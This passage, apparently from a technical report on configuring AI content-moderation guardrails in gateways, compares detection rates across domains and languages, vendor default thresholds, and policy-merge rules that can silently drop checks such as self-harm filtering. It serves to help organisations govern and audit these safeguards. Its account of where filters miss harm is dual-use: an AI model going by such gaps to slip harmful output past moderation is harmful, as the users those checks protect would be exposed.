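Both studies used detectors that read a model's internal activity, which a gateway cannot access when the model belongs to an outside lab. But thresholds for text-based guardrails can also fail to carry over to new inputs. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) calibrated a text-similarity guardrail until it raised no alerts on 192 legitimate replies from each of two AI models. When the researchers then changed the task templates and the format of the source material, the guardrail flagged 15 of 192 legitimate replies from the first model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the second (35.9%). Requiring stricter evidence for an alert also cut correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

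Subject matter affects misses as well. *Poly-Guard* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples that language models had written from the safety policies of eight domains, including finance, law and education. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails caught 80% of harmful examples in cybersecurity, 53% in finance and 33% in law. Meta's LlamaGuard 4 caught 76% in cybersecurity and 23% in education. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety caught none of the finance examples. Its harm categories are hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, so requests for help with money laundering are probably outside its scope at any threshold. The guardrails may have changed since 2025, and the examples were synthetic. Real posts show a milder version of the pattern. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) analysed 3,306 posts from the social network Bluesky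 and found that models' balance between the two errors differed for rudeness, intolerance and threats.

Overall scores can hide differences in how much harm a guardrail catches at a given threshold. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces a guardrail of that name, compared it with other models after setting each model's threshold to flag at most 5% of safe items. On requests, Iris and DeepSeek had almost the same F1 (88.8% and 88.5%), a common score that combines precision with the share of harm caught. Under the 5% limit, Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%. Iris caught only 61.1% of requests about chemical weapons, because the same cutoff applied to every category.

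Some guardrails offer little choice of threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing. When limited to a 1% false positive rate, the guardrail caught only about a tenth as much harm as it did without that limit.

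### Languages

An organisation's applications may also serve people who write in different languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. The harmless cases resembled hate on purpose, for example by quoting a slur in order to object to it, and the harmful ones contained no slurs or swearing. One system was a toxicity classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5:

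| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| French | 41.9% | 54.3% |
| English | 51.8% | 42.1% |
| Portuguese | 57.8% | 24.6% |
| Mandarin | 61.8% | 18.6% |

The classifier's typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. A single threshold was therefore lenient for French speakers and harsh for Portuguese speakers, though nobody had chosen to treat them differently. Separate thresholds would spread the errors more evenly across languages but remove few of them, because in every language the classifier ranked hateful cases above harmless ones only slightly better than chance. PolyGuard, a newer and larger guardrail, missed 0.7% of the hateful cases in English and 40% in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

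These error rates are higher than ordinary traffic would produce, since the harmless cases were deliberately difficult. PolyGuard's designers also built it to judge requests to chatbots, not hate speech. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a safety company. Still, the same cases and threshold produced very different errors between languages, and that comparison doesn't depend on how common such cases are.

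The reason can be as simple as the script a user writes in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a non-Latin script alone raises the score for unsafe content, and its developers designed their training data to remove it. English can also be the less protected language. For *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. In 22 configurations, the models were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured the models' own refusals rather than separate filters, but its results are a reason not to guess which group of users a threshold will fail.

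### The case for the platform team

The usual reason for setting the threshold centrally is consistency. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* promotes "uniform protection" across an organisation's accounts and applications, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor floor settings* presents central minimums as a way for security chiefs to enforce a baseline. A customer who gets an answer from one of the bank's chatbots and a refusal from another could reasonably complain. But the same threshold can produce different error rates in different products. If it wrongly blocks 5% of harmless messages in one product and 27% in another, a bank that wants to treat its customers alike needs a different threshold for each.

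Expertise is a better reason for the platform team to choose the threshold. Few application teams know how to calibrate a classifier, while a platform team can learn the skill once, use it for fifty products and build the tools for testing. However, knowing how to measure error rates doesn't tell the team how serious an error is. The gateway's logs show how often a guardrail allows and blocks requests, but *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out that these rates are not estimates of its errors. Estimating errors requires examples that somebody has labelled as harmful or harmless, and for a mortgage chatbot the labeller needs to understand mortgage customers.

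Central control also makes auditing easier, because an auditor can examine one setting, one history of changes and one person's reasons. But a gateway can record all changes centrally even when application teams make them.

An application team hears from customers whom the filter wrongly blocked but may never learn of a harmful message that got through, so it will be tempted to loosen the threshold. This justifies a limit on how lenient any team can be, but it doesn't show that the platform team would choose well. The platform team will be tempted to tighten the threshold, because it takes the blame for a publicised failure and seldom hears about the customers who gave up after being blocked.

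### The case for the application team

The application team knows the context, such as whether a question about painkillers comes from a pharmacist's tool or a homework helper. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* recommends basing filter settings on tests for a specific model, application and deployment scenario. The platform team could ask about context on a form, but this works better for facts that don't change, such as the product's purpose, than for a chatbot whose users keep finding new uses for it.

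The team also knows its users, including which languages they write in, but it may not know the base rate of harmful requests. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a team would need to label tens of thousands of randomly sampled requests to get a decent estimate. Measuring error rates for each group of users also takes many labelled examples. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the typical error rate is 10%, it takes about 200 test cases per language to detect reliably that one language's error rate is ten percentage points higher, and about 800 to detect a five-point difference. A platform team can pool labelled examples from many products, so each product needs fewer of its own.

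The strongest argument for letting the application team choose the threshold is that it sees the abandoned purchases and reads the complaints, so it is best placed to estimate c_block, and often c_miss as well. *External Experience Serving in Production LLM Systems* (2026), which used data from a working moderation system, calls for "application-specific balancing" of the two errors. But some of the harm from a miss falls outside the product. If the mortgage chatbot gives dangerous advice, the whole bank may face a regulator, and the customer may suffer more than the team's estimate allows for.

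Chaturvedi and colleagues call the threshold an accountability decision and, for similar reasons, place the choice in the application layer. They hold that no value is correct everywhere, so someone has to calibrate the threshold on labelled examples from the deployment and weigh false alarms against misses by their consequences there. They were writing about detectors for hallucinations, or unsupported statements by a model, but the reasoning also applies to harm filters. Their application layer has two accountable actors, the application developer and the deploying organisation, and both must follow policy from the organisation's governance layer. Their review therefore supports letting the application team choose within limits that the organisation sets, but it doesn't test whether this works better than a central choice.

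The cost formula suggests a similar division of labour. The base rate and the two costs depend on the product, while the error rates at each threshold need careful measurement. The platform team could measure those rates on labelled messages from each application and publish them as a curve. The application team would then choose a point on the curve and give signed reasons for its choice. The organisation would limit how lenient that choice could be, to account for harms to others. If a small application team had no labelled data, the platform team would need to choose for it until it had some.

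### Who can change a threshold in practice

Vendors' permission rules don't closely match any of these arguments. The rules differ mainly in whether the vendor, a central administrator or an individual project makes the final decision.

| Product | Who can adjust the threshold | Who can switch a filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's model service | Any customer, choosing among three severity levels | Customers approved by Microsoft, for the four harm categories |
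| Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway | Whoever can edit the gateway's policy | The same people, by leaving out a category |
| Google Cloud's Model Armor | Template editors, down to a minimum set by a floor administrator | A floor administrator can disable inherited minimums for a project |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails, with central enforcement | The organisation's management account; members can add stricter rules | The management account, not members |

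Microsoft is unusual in restricting how its customers set their filters. Any customer can set the filters for violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm to block content of low severity and above, medium and above, or high only. Turning one of these filters off, or having it label content without blocking, requires Microsoft's approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and according to Microsoft's guide to the classic version of its Foundry portal, it is not currently possible to become one. New customers therefore have to block at least high-severity content in these four categories. However, any customer can turn off the filter for attempts to bypass a model's safety training.

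"Customer" here means the whole organisation. The bank's own permissions, not Microsoft's approval rule, determine whether its platform team or its application team can move the slider. A developer may not need access to the slider, because an application can name a different filter configuration in a request header, and that configuration replaces the usual one for that request. Someone must already have created the alternative, but then anyone who can edit the application's code can switch to it.

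In Microsoft's gateway, Azure API Management, by contrast, the policy's editor can set the threshold for each category to a whole number from 0, the most restrictive, to 7. The editor can apply the policy to the entire gateway, a workspace, a product or a single API, so applications can have different thresholds. The list of categories is optional. If the organisation hosts its own model behind the gateway, there may be no second Microsoft filter to catch what an omitted category would have blocked.

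Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* describes a Model Armor Floor Setting Admin role, whose holders set minimum detection thresholds. Application teams can write their own templates, but Model Armor rejects any template less strict than the applicable floor. A project's own floor settings can replace or disable the ones it inherits, so the strength of a central limit depends on who holds the admin role.

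AWS gives the central team the firmest control. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026) describes how an administrator in the management account creates a numbered version of a guardrail, which member accounts cannot modify, and attaches it to chosen accounts. An application team can add its own guardrail, but where the two overlap, the more restrictive control applies. The team can therefore make its filter stricter without asking anyone, but if the central threshold wrongly blocks its customers, it has to persuade the administrator to change it.

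## Whose setting applies when several teams configure one route

When a central guardrail overlaps with an application's own, AWS applies the stricter control. In gateways built on Kubernetes' Gateway API, an application team's policy replaces the platform team's policy entirely unless the product's designers choose otherwise. This removes even the platform team's settings that the application team never mentioned.

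### Three roles and one route

In the original design of Kubernetes, developers controlled every aspect of how their applications reached users. Gateway API's *Roles and Personas* explains that this didn't fit practice, because organisations share clusters and the people who share them have different concerns. The designers of Gateway API therefore work with three roles, each with a named character:

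- Ian is an infrastructure provider. He looks after equipment that serves many tenants, often as an employee of a cloud company.
- Chihiro is a cluster operator. They handle policies, network access and permissions for everyone who uses a cluster.
- Ana is an application developer. She cares about what her application does for the business and probably sees Kubernetes as "pure friction".

Chihiro is on the platform team and Ana is on an application team. The designers expect that in a large organisation three people will fill the roles, probably in different groups and "perhaps with little direct contact".

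Ian defines a class of gateways with common settings, Chihiro creates a gateway of that class, and Ana writes a route from it to her service, the backend. Class, gateway, route and backend form a hierarchy, and a setting near the top can apply to everything below it.

None of these has a standard field for a self-harm threshold. Whoever wants one writes a separate object, called a policy, that names a target and the settings to apply to it. This method, called policy attachment, leaves the target's text unchanged, so an organisation can let one person edit the target and another edit the policy. For instance, Chihiro could let Ana set a rate limit on a service without letting her change the service's ports. The drawback is that Ana can read her whole route without learning that a guardrail applies to it.

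### Working out the effective policy

Several policies may affect the same request. Gateway API's *GEP-713* describes how software should combine them into one effective policy:

1. Trace a path down the hierarchy, such as class, gateway, route and backend.
2. List the policies attached along that path, from the most specific to the most general.
3. Take the two most general ones. The policy attached higher up is the "established" one and the other is the "challenger". If both have the same target, the older one is established, and if they are equally old, alphabetical order decides.
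4. Combine the two with a merge strategy, a rule that takes two policies and returns one.
5. Put the result back in the list and repeat until only one policy is left.

The policy that takes effect depends on the path a request takes, so a service that can be reached in two ways may have two effective policies. In an example from kgateway, a team's route sits below two parent routes, one of which gives priority to the parent's policies and the other to the child's. The software applies the team's single policy to requests that arrive through the second parent and ignores it for requests that arrive through the first. A team that tested its chatbot at one address could therefore be wrong about how the filter behaves at another.

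If a type of policy supports several merge strategies, the established policy determines which one to use, so the team higher up decides whether its settings are defaults or mandatory. With three levels, however, the lowest team can override a mandatory setting from the top, because each combined policy takes on the merge strategy of the lower of its two parts. Suppose Ian attaches a mandatory policy to the class, Chihiro attaches an ordinary default to the gateway, and Ana attaches a policy to her route. Ian's settings replace Chihiro's, but the result is now a default, so Ana's settings replace it. Under Gateway API's *GEP-2649*, an earlier proposal with the status "Declined", Ian's settings would have taken precedence over both. The newer procedure is provisional, a label for features that few products have adopted, and operators who rely on a mandatory setting at the top should test how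 their own gateway handles three levels.

### Four merge strategies

The specification defines four main strategies for combining policies from different levels: atomic defaults, atomic overrides, patch defaults and patch overrides. Atomic strategies apply one policy as a whole, while patch strategies merge the two field by field. The lower-level policy takes precedence with defaults, and the higher-level one does with overrides.

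Suppose a guardrail policy sets the severity level at which the filter blocks each category of harm, so a lower number is stricter. (Gateway API defines no such policy.) The platform team's policy on the gateway sets self-harm to 2 and violence to 4. An application team runs a writing tool for crime novelists, and its policy on the route sets violence to 6 and hate to 4.

| Strategy | Status | What applies | Self-harm | Violence | Hate |
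|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic defaults | Standard | The route's policy only | No check | 6 | 4 |
| Patch defaults | Experimental | Both, with the route's value where they conflict | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Atomic overrides | Experimental | The gateway's policy only | 2 | 4 | No check |
| Patch overrides | Experimental | Both, with the gateway's value where they conflict | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Under atomic defaults, the application team's change to allow fictional murders also removes the self-harm check. With atomic overrides, the platform team's mandatory policy removes the hate check that the application team had added. Making a central policy mandatory can therefore leave an application with less protection than its own team had chosen.

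Patch overrides look safest in the table only because the gateway happened to have the stricter value for violence. If the route belonged to a children's service that had set violence to 2, patch overrides would loosen it to 4, because an override sets a fixed value rather than a minimum level of protection. AWS's rule of applying every guardrail and the strictest control would keep the 2.

A policy's designers can also define a field as a minimum. In an example from Gateway API, a security team overrides "minimumTLSVersion", which sets the oldest version of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, that a gateway may use. Gateway owners can't lower the minimum, but they can use a newer version. A guardrail policy could also have a field for the most lenient threshold that a route may choose.

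The result of a patch strategy also depends on the file format. Patch strategies use JSON Merge Patch, a standard that merges named fields but replaces lists whole. If the guardrail's designers had written the categories as a list, patch defaults would produce the same result as atomic defaults, with no self-harm check. The designers would have chosen that format, not the platform team or the application team.

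### What the fallback means for ownership

Atomic defaults are the required fallback. If the designers of a policy type let it affect several kinds of object and specify no merge strategy, the specification obliges them to implement atomic defaults. (Where a policy can attach to only one kind of object and affects nothing below it, the fallback is simpler: the oldest policy applies and the software rejects the rest.)

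Under the fallback, the application team may control more than it realises. When the novelists' team attaches a policy to its route, it in effect decides the self-harm setting too, though nobody on the team discussed it. The platform team may still believe that it runs a self-harm check on every route, but its policy applies only to teams that haven't written their own. Unless a vendor's default supplies the check, the novelists' route loses it without either team having chosen to remove it.

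An advantage of atomic merging is that one team writes the whole effective policy, so an auditor needs to read only one file and the author can test exactly what will run. A patched policy combines settings from different policies, and perhaps nobody has tested the combination. A missing field in a retry or timeout policy probably causes a nuisance that someone notices, but a missing safety check may produce no symptom until a harmful message gets through.

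Gateway API's specification lists 23 types of policy in use across its own project and five others, and none appears under either of the four-way table's override strategies. Eight support atomic defaults and two support patch defaults. Ten use custom rules, alone or alongside a default strategy, and some of those rules may work as overrides.

### Inheritance in real gateways

agentgateway, an open-source gateway for AI traffic, shows how much can depend on where a product's designers put the guardrail setting. According to agentgateway's *Targeting and merging*, the software merges policies field by field and treats its guardrail setting, "promptGuard", as a single field. If the route's policy sets only other fields, the gateway's prompt guard still applies. If both policies set a prompt guard, the route's replaces the gateway's whole, as under atomic defaults.

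An operator can stop route owners from replacing some settings by marking a policy "Override". But agentgateway accepts this option only for the traffic section of a policy, which covers settings such as rate limits. The prompt guard belongs to the backend section, where the more specific policy always takes precedence. Chihiro could therefore use the option to make a limit of one request per minute mandatory, but not to make a self-harm filter mandatory.

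The rules can also change with a software update. agentgateway's *Release notes* say that before version 1.5, setting even one AI field directly on a backend made agentgateway drop every field of any AI policy attached to it, including its prompt guards. Version 1.5 merges the backend's settings with the policy's. Operators have to review their configurations before upgrading, because a prompt guard that previously had no effect may start to block messages, even though neither team has edited anything.

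agentgateway treats rules about access differently from rules about content. When several levels each have a "Require" rule, such as one that demands a particular header, a request has to satisfy all of them. Its engineers could presumably have made prompt guards add up in the same way, with each level able to block a message and none able to cancel another level's check.

kgateway offers the operator a clearer choice. By default, a child route's policies take precedence over its parent's. kgateway's *Policy merging* describes a setting on the parent, "ShallowMergePreferParent", that reverses the order, and recommends it to platform operators who must enforce authentication on every delegated route. The operator has to know about the setting and turn it on.

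NGINX's guardrail policy can attach to a gateway or a route, and the route's policy takes precedence. The policy names the service that inspects the text, so a route's policy can change which service is used as well as whether inspection happens. According to NGINX's *Custom policies*, all settings in the product's inherited policies are defaults, so operators cannot make them overrides. According to Envoy Gateway's *Gateway API Extensions*, only the most specific configuration takes effect unless someone sets the "mergeType" field, which lets a route's policy combine with its parent's.

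### Ana, Chihiro and the missing retries

Precedence rules are little help to a team that doesn't know a policy exists. The Gateway API specification calls this the discoverability problem and illustrates it with a parable about two coworkers, Ana and Chihiro.

Ana releases a new version of the "baker" service, and Chihiro texts her that it is slow and overloaded. Ana finds that failed requests are being retried, although she never configured retries, and she lacks permission to view retry policies. Chihiro then finds a retry policy covering Ana's whole namespace, which they had missed among the many policies on the dashboard, and deletes it. Alarms go off for every service in the namespace, because the services had been failing regularly, probably for months, and the retries had hidden the failures. Chihiro restores the policy and counts about 47 policies affecting Ana's part of the system,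 none of which Ana can read. Ana rolls back her release.

A guardrail can hide a model's weakness in the same way. An application team that tests its chatbot behind the gateway's filter may attribute the filter's refusals to the model, and discover the mistake only when somebody removes the filter.

According to the specification, policy attachment adds a fourth role, the "Policy Admin", whose actions are "largely invisible to the Application Developer" unless someone solves the discoverability problem. The Policy Admin may not see the effects either. For example, Chihiro deleted the policy without knowing how many services relied on it.

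### What a team needs to see

According to the specification, a route's owner should be able to learn up to three things, in increasing order of usefulness: that some policy affects the route, which policy it is, and what its settings are. The Policy Admin needs to see what a policy affects, including how many things.

Software should also mark every object that a policy affects, but this recommendation is experimental and hard to carry out fully. If each route displayed its complete effective policy, one edit to a top-level policy could force the software to update every route below it, which can overload the server that stores the cluster's configuration. The command-line tool gwctl can display effective policies instead.

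Status reports can also mislead. When two equally specific policies set the same field, agentgateway uses the older policy's value, yet both policies may be shown as accepted and attached, with no sign that a field was dropped. An engineer who checked only the status would conclude that the newer guardrail was working. AWS gives its customers more information. A member account can see the centrally enforced guardrail in its console and query the policy in effect, and each model response includes information about the guardrails that AWS enforced.

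The specification's three items are enough to debug a route, but not to account for a safety setting. If a manager or regulator asks why the chatbot ignored a veiled threat of suicide, the application team needs to know who set the threshold, when and why, and whether anyone tested it on the team's own traffic. The team also needs notice of changes and a sample of the messages the filter blocked. A policy's required parts are its targets, settings and status, so it includes a reason only if the organisation adds one.

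The platform team could do much of this without giving up any control. Kubernetes has separate permissions for reading and editing, so Chihiro could let Ana read all 47 policies without letting her change any. Until Ana can read them, it is hard to see how she could be held responsible for those settings, although it is fair to expect her to ask what they are.

### Mandatory settings or recorded exceptions

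If central settings are only defaults, a bank that promises to check all its chatbots for self-harm depends on every application team's route files to keep that promise. A mandatory setting makes the promise easier to keep and to audit. AWS advertises that a security team using central enforcement no longer has to verify each account's configuration. GEP-2649 gives a more principled reason. In its example, a gateway's owner imposes a maximum timeout so that route owners don't leak connections. The route owners bear only some of the consequences of their choices, as an application team does when a harmful answer hurts someone outside its product.

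A mistake in a central policy affects more teams, though. AWS warns that a wrong guardrail identifier in the central policy can leave safeguards unenforced and make models unusable. Even a correct setting can do damage, as when the strict threshold left the coding assistant worse off than it would have been with no filter. If the platform team has to approve every change, the application team's customers will keep having requests wrongly blocked until it approves a fix.

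Local exceptions can work if the default is strict enough that nobody gets a lenient setting through inattention. Red Hat's *Chapter 8. Override your Gateway policies for auth and rate limiting* uses this pattern for access control, with one policy that denies all requests and another that accepts specific keys on one application's route. A bank could similarly set a strict violence threshold and let the novelists' team replace it, provided the team records the new value, the tests behind it, who approved it and a review date. The team needs to review the exception because its reason may no longer hold when the product changes. The platform team can also use the records to check the default, which is probably wrong if thirty of fifty teams need the same exception. But under atomic defaults, an exception for one category removes the rest of the central policy, so this approach needs a gateway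 that merges each category's settings separately.

The choice doesn't have to be the same for every part of a guardrail. In GEP-2649's example of a policy for caching web pages, the gateway's owner makes caching mandatory but leaves the details as defaults, one of which a route's owner then changes. The bank could likewise require a self-harm check on every customer-facing route and let each application team choose its own threshold within a limit. That seems the best division, because teams often change a threshold deliberately but rarely leave out a check deliberately. Neither agentgateway's prompt guard nor NGINX's inherited defaults can lock one part and leave the other open, so a bank using either would have to enforce the rule by reviewing changes to route policies before they go live.

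## How default settings spread

A bank that lets each application team choose its own threshold still needs some value in place until a team does so. That value is usually a default, and often somebody outside the bank picked it. Four defaults determine what a guardrail does before anyone at the bank has made a decision:

- whether the guardrail is on
- which classifier it uses
- which categories of harm it checks
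- the threshold at which it acts in each category

Default settings can come from different organisations. The maker of a classifier defines the categories and the scoring scale. A gateway vendor decides whether its product calls that classifier by default and what score triggers a block. The vendor also publishes sample configurations, and if a platform team copies one into its own gateway, the application teams inherit those settings. Anyone in this chain can change a value, but if no one does, the original stays in effect.

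### One classifier in several products

Many gateways can call Azure AI Content Safety, a classifier that Microsoft sells as a cloud service, so it shows how far defaults can diverge. It scores text separately for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The full scale runs from 0 to 7, and a shorter one has only 0 (safe), 2 (low), 4 (medium) and 6 (high).

Microsoft switches its filters on for nearly all the text models in its model service and sets all four categories to medium for both prompts and answers. But the gateway products check nothing until somebody adds the guardrail. Once an operator applies the policy in MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy*, it blocks at 2 in every category. MuleSoft added the first version to its gateway on 15 May 2026. The defaults in the cloud product of WSO2, another gateway vendor, are 4 for hate, 5 for sexual content, 3 for self-harm and 4 for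 violence, according to WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation*. WSO2's gateway for operators who write their own configuration files defaults to -1 in every category, which the company's *Azure Content Safety* defines as off.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, leaves the guardrail off after an operator defines it, unless the operator also sets "default_on" to true or a request names it. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* describes a severity setting but gives no default for it. An older LiteLLM component, in a copy of the code from April 2025, used a severity threshold of 4 in all categories. Azure API Management and Kong's gateway have no default threshold and require the operator to enter a number for each category. TrueFoundry's gateway lets customers connect their own Azure account and uses a default threshold of 2, according to the company's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail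 Integration*.

Suppose the classifier scores two messages. In the first, someone grieving for a friend who died by suicide describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. The second is an advertisement for an adult product. The first gets a self-harm score of 2, the second gets a sexual score of 4, and all other scores are 0. The table assumes that an operator has added each guardrail to check these categories and left all its other settings at their defaults.

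| Product | On before anyone adds it? | Self-harm threshold | Sexual threshold | First message (self-harm 2) | Second message (sexual 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's model service | Yes | 4 | 4 | Passes | Blocks |
| MuleSoft | No | 2 | 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| TrueFoundry, with the customer's Azure account | No | 2 | 2 | Blocks | Blocks |
| WSO2, cloud | No | 3 | 5 | Passes | Passes |
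| WSO2, file-configured gateway | No | Off | Off | Passes | Passes |
| LiteLLM | No | None given | None given | Passes | Passes |
| Microsoft's API Management | No | Operator must enter one | Operator must enter one | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry |
| Kong | No | Operator must enter one | Operator must enter one | Depends on the entry | Depends on the entry |

The two messages pass through WSO2's products and LiteLLM for different reasons. WSO2's cloud product scores them as acceptable. WSO2's file-configured gateway asks Azure to score only the categories with a threshold of 0 or more, so by default it requests no scores. LiteLLM does not run the check.

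Blocking the first message isn't obviously safer. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a very similar plea for advice, and the category also covers people seeking professional help. MuleSoft's default blocks the message and returns an error to the application, so the grieving person sees a helpline number only if the application's developers have written that response. MuleSoft also publishes a sample configuration that lets the message through by raising the self-harm threshold to 4, with a comment that this allows low-severity discussion.

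Tightening MuleSoft's default from 2 to 0 may have no effect. The company describes 0 as the strictest setting and says it blocks any severity above 0. But the policy uses the four-level scale, on which the lowest score above 0 is 2, so by that description the two settings block the same messages.

WSO2's cloud defaults are looser than the advice in its manual for the file-configured gateway. The manual gives typical settings of 2–3 for hate, 1–2 for self-harm and, in general use, 3–4 for sexual content and 1–2 for violence. All four cloud defaults are above these ranges. The cloud guide doesn't explain why, so a bank's platform team couldn't cite it to justify a self-harm threshold of 3.

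### How a number loses its meaning

A threshold makes sense only with its scale, and the description of that scale can change between the classifier's maker and the operator. WSO2's cloud guide labels a score of 3 as low severity, while its guide for the file-configured gateway labels it medium. An engineer who wanted to block "medium and above" could reasonably enter 4 in the cloud product and 3 in the file-configured gateway, although both send text to the same classifier.

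Kong's *Use Azure Content Safety plugin*, a tutorial for an older version of the company's gateway, describes the four-level scale as running from 1 to 4. It sets every category to 2 and says this filters moderately harmful content while allowing lower-risk material. On Azure's actual scale, 2 is the lowest harmful level, so this setting blocks everything the classifier rates as harmful. In the tutorial's test, a user who receives a wrong answer to a sum replies, "You lied, I hate you!" The classifier gives the conversation a hate score of 2, and the gateway rejects it.

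Guides that pass on a default setting can leave out the warnings that came with it. Microsoft trained and tested its text filters for these four categories on eight languages, and it tells customers to run their own tests because quality may vary in others. *Azure Content Safety*, a guide for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software library, which can also call the classifier, repeats this warning, but MuleSoft's and WSO2's guides do not. A platform team that read only those two companies' guides could apply the default threshold to customers who write in Polish or Hindi without learning that Microsoft had not trained the classifier specifically for those languages.

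The any-guardrail library also has a less visible default, which is to judge a message by the highest of its four category scores. It blocks at 2. If an operator switches to the average without changing that threshold, the advertisement, with scores of 4, 0, 0 and 0, averages 1 and passes. The grieving person's message, which averages 0.5, also passes.

### Samples as unofficial defaults

If a product has no default threshold, its sample configuration is likely to become the default in practice. A required field ensures that someone enters a number, but that person may copy it from the manual.

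The two gateways with required fields show how much this could matter. Microsoft's sample for API Management sets hate and violence to 4 and leaves out the other two categories, so an operator who pasted it unchanged would let both messages through. Kong's sample sets all four categories to 2 and would block both. Neither sample is necessarily a recommendation. People who write samples usually want to demonstrate the format, and a short example does this better than a complete one.

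Sample configurations can also turn safety checks on by default. LiteLLM's sample sets "default_on" to true for the harm classifier but not for the check on attempts to manipulate the model. An operator who copies the file gets the harm check on every request, but the manipulation check only when an application specifies it. The operator may assume this difference reflects a deliberate safety policy, but it may only be there to show that the setting is optional.

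At least one company has reproduced such material under its own name. haimaker's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* has the heading "Start haimaker Gateway" above a command that starts LiteLLM, and it lists the same default, off. LiteLLM's default has therefore reached another vendor's customers. The copied text is also out of date. Its sample request names GPT-3.5 Turbo, while LiteLLM's current guide names a GPT-6 model.

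Some samples are wrong. A second WSO2 guide, with the same title as the cloud guide, sets the violence threshold to 4 but shows the gateway blocking the message "I need to buy guns." In the sample output, the message has a violence score of 2 and the threshold is 1. With the threshold set to 4, the message would pass, so a team that copied the settings and relied on the example would expect a stricter filter than it had.

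The default threshold is 2 in MuleSoft's policy, TrueFoundry's integration and any-guardrail. Kong's tutorial and WSO2's *Azure Content Safety Content Moderation Guardrail*, a guide to a third WSO2 product, also use 2 as their sample value. Microsoft's own model service uses 4. Engineers may have copied the 2 from one another, or several may have separately chosen the lowest score that counts as harmful. None of the guides gives error rates to support a threshold of 2.

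### When the vendor also picks the classifier

With Azure Content Safety, the operator at least knows which classifier produces the scores. Some gateways choose the classifier for the customer. Databricks, for example, uses Meta's safety model Llama Guard 2-8B as the fixed filter in an older gateway product. Databricks' *Governance for model serving endpoints (legacy)* still documents this arrangement but labels the product as legacy and directs customers to Unity Gateway, so the example may not apply to the company's current gateway. Meta has since released newer versions of Llama Guard, including Llama Guard 4, which Kang and colleagues tested in 2025.

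The same product has a built-in check for personal data that looks for five US categories, including social security numbers. A European bank that switched it on would get a filter designed mainly for US formats, and adjusting a threshold would not change that.

A vendor that picks the classifier can also replace it. TrueFoundry offers a built-in content filter that needs no outside account. In an earlier version of TrueFoundry's *Content Moderation Guardrail*, the filter ran on Azure Content Safety with a default severity of 2. TrueFoundry now runs it on OpenAI's moderation service, which scores text from 0 to 1, with a default of 0.5. The company converted existing settings automatically:

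| Old threshold (Azure severity) | New threshold (OpenAI score) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.9 |

No table of this kind can make two classifiers agree, although TrueFoundry calls the new values equivalent. If Azure ranks one message as more harmful than another and OpenAI ranks them the other way round, no threshold on OpenAI's scale will reproduce the old decisions for both. A vendor could choose each new threshold to keep the overall false positive rate the same on a sample of traffic, but the wrongful blocks would still fall on different people.

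TrueFoundry also changed what the categories cover. It kept Azure's four headings but sorted OpenAI's categories under them. Violence, which used to cover physical violence, threats and graphic injury, now also covers instructions or advice for wrongdoing. Hate now includes harassment of an individual. A customer who had chosen to check only for violence would have a broader filter than before.

Configuration files with the old severity number still work because TrueFoundry converts the number each time. A bank's file could therefore contain a 2 before and after the switch, and its version history would show no edit. According to the current guide, the provider behind the filter may change again without notice. This is a serious gap for a bank that relies on configuration history to explain its safety decisions, because the history would name an engineer who chose the threshold for a different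 classifier.

### Whether operators keep the defaults

The effect of differences between products' default settings depends on how many operators keep the defaults. None of the guides in the comparison gives that figure. Cloud providers could count unchanged settings, but the count would not show why they were unchanged. A team might have tested a threshold and been satisfied with it, or never opened the settings. An application team might also have wanted a change but been unable to get the platform team to make it.

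Defaults tend to persist in other areas too. Pension savers, for example, often stay in whatever plan their employer enrolled them in. The comparison with guardrails is loose. Platform engineers configure infrastructure as part of their job, so they may scrutinize a gateway's default more than savers scrutinize a pension form. But an application team may need another team's permission and a software release to change a default, while a saver can usually switch plans alone.

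Operators are likely to loosen strict defaults more often than they tighten lenient ones, because wrongful blocks produce complaints and misses often go unnoticed. A lenient default, or a category that is off, will last longest where nobody looks for missed harm. Vendors could test this prediction by checking their own records for how often customers raise and lower thresholds.

Product design can make a default harder to question. TrueFoundry advises operators to start its content filter in audit mode, which records what the filter would have blocked, and to adjust the threshold before enforcing it. But the default mode is "enforce", so operators who accept the default settings skip the recommended trial.

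### Shared classifiers and shared errors

Products that call the same classifier can be expected to make the same mistakes, which makes their common defaults matter more. For example, if Azure gives a self-harm score of 0 to a message that only hints at self-harm, the message will pass both MuleSoft's strict default and WSO2's loose one.

The effect is easiest to see when one request goes through two filters, as when a gateway checks a message before the model service checks it again. If each filter misses a share m of harmful messages, the share that gets past both is:

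m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same messages. Suppose each filter misses 10%:

| Correlation between misses | Harmful messages that pass both filters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

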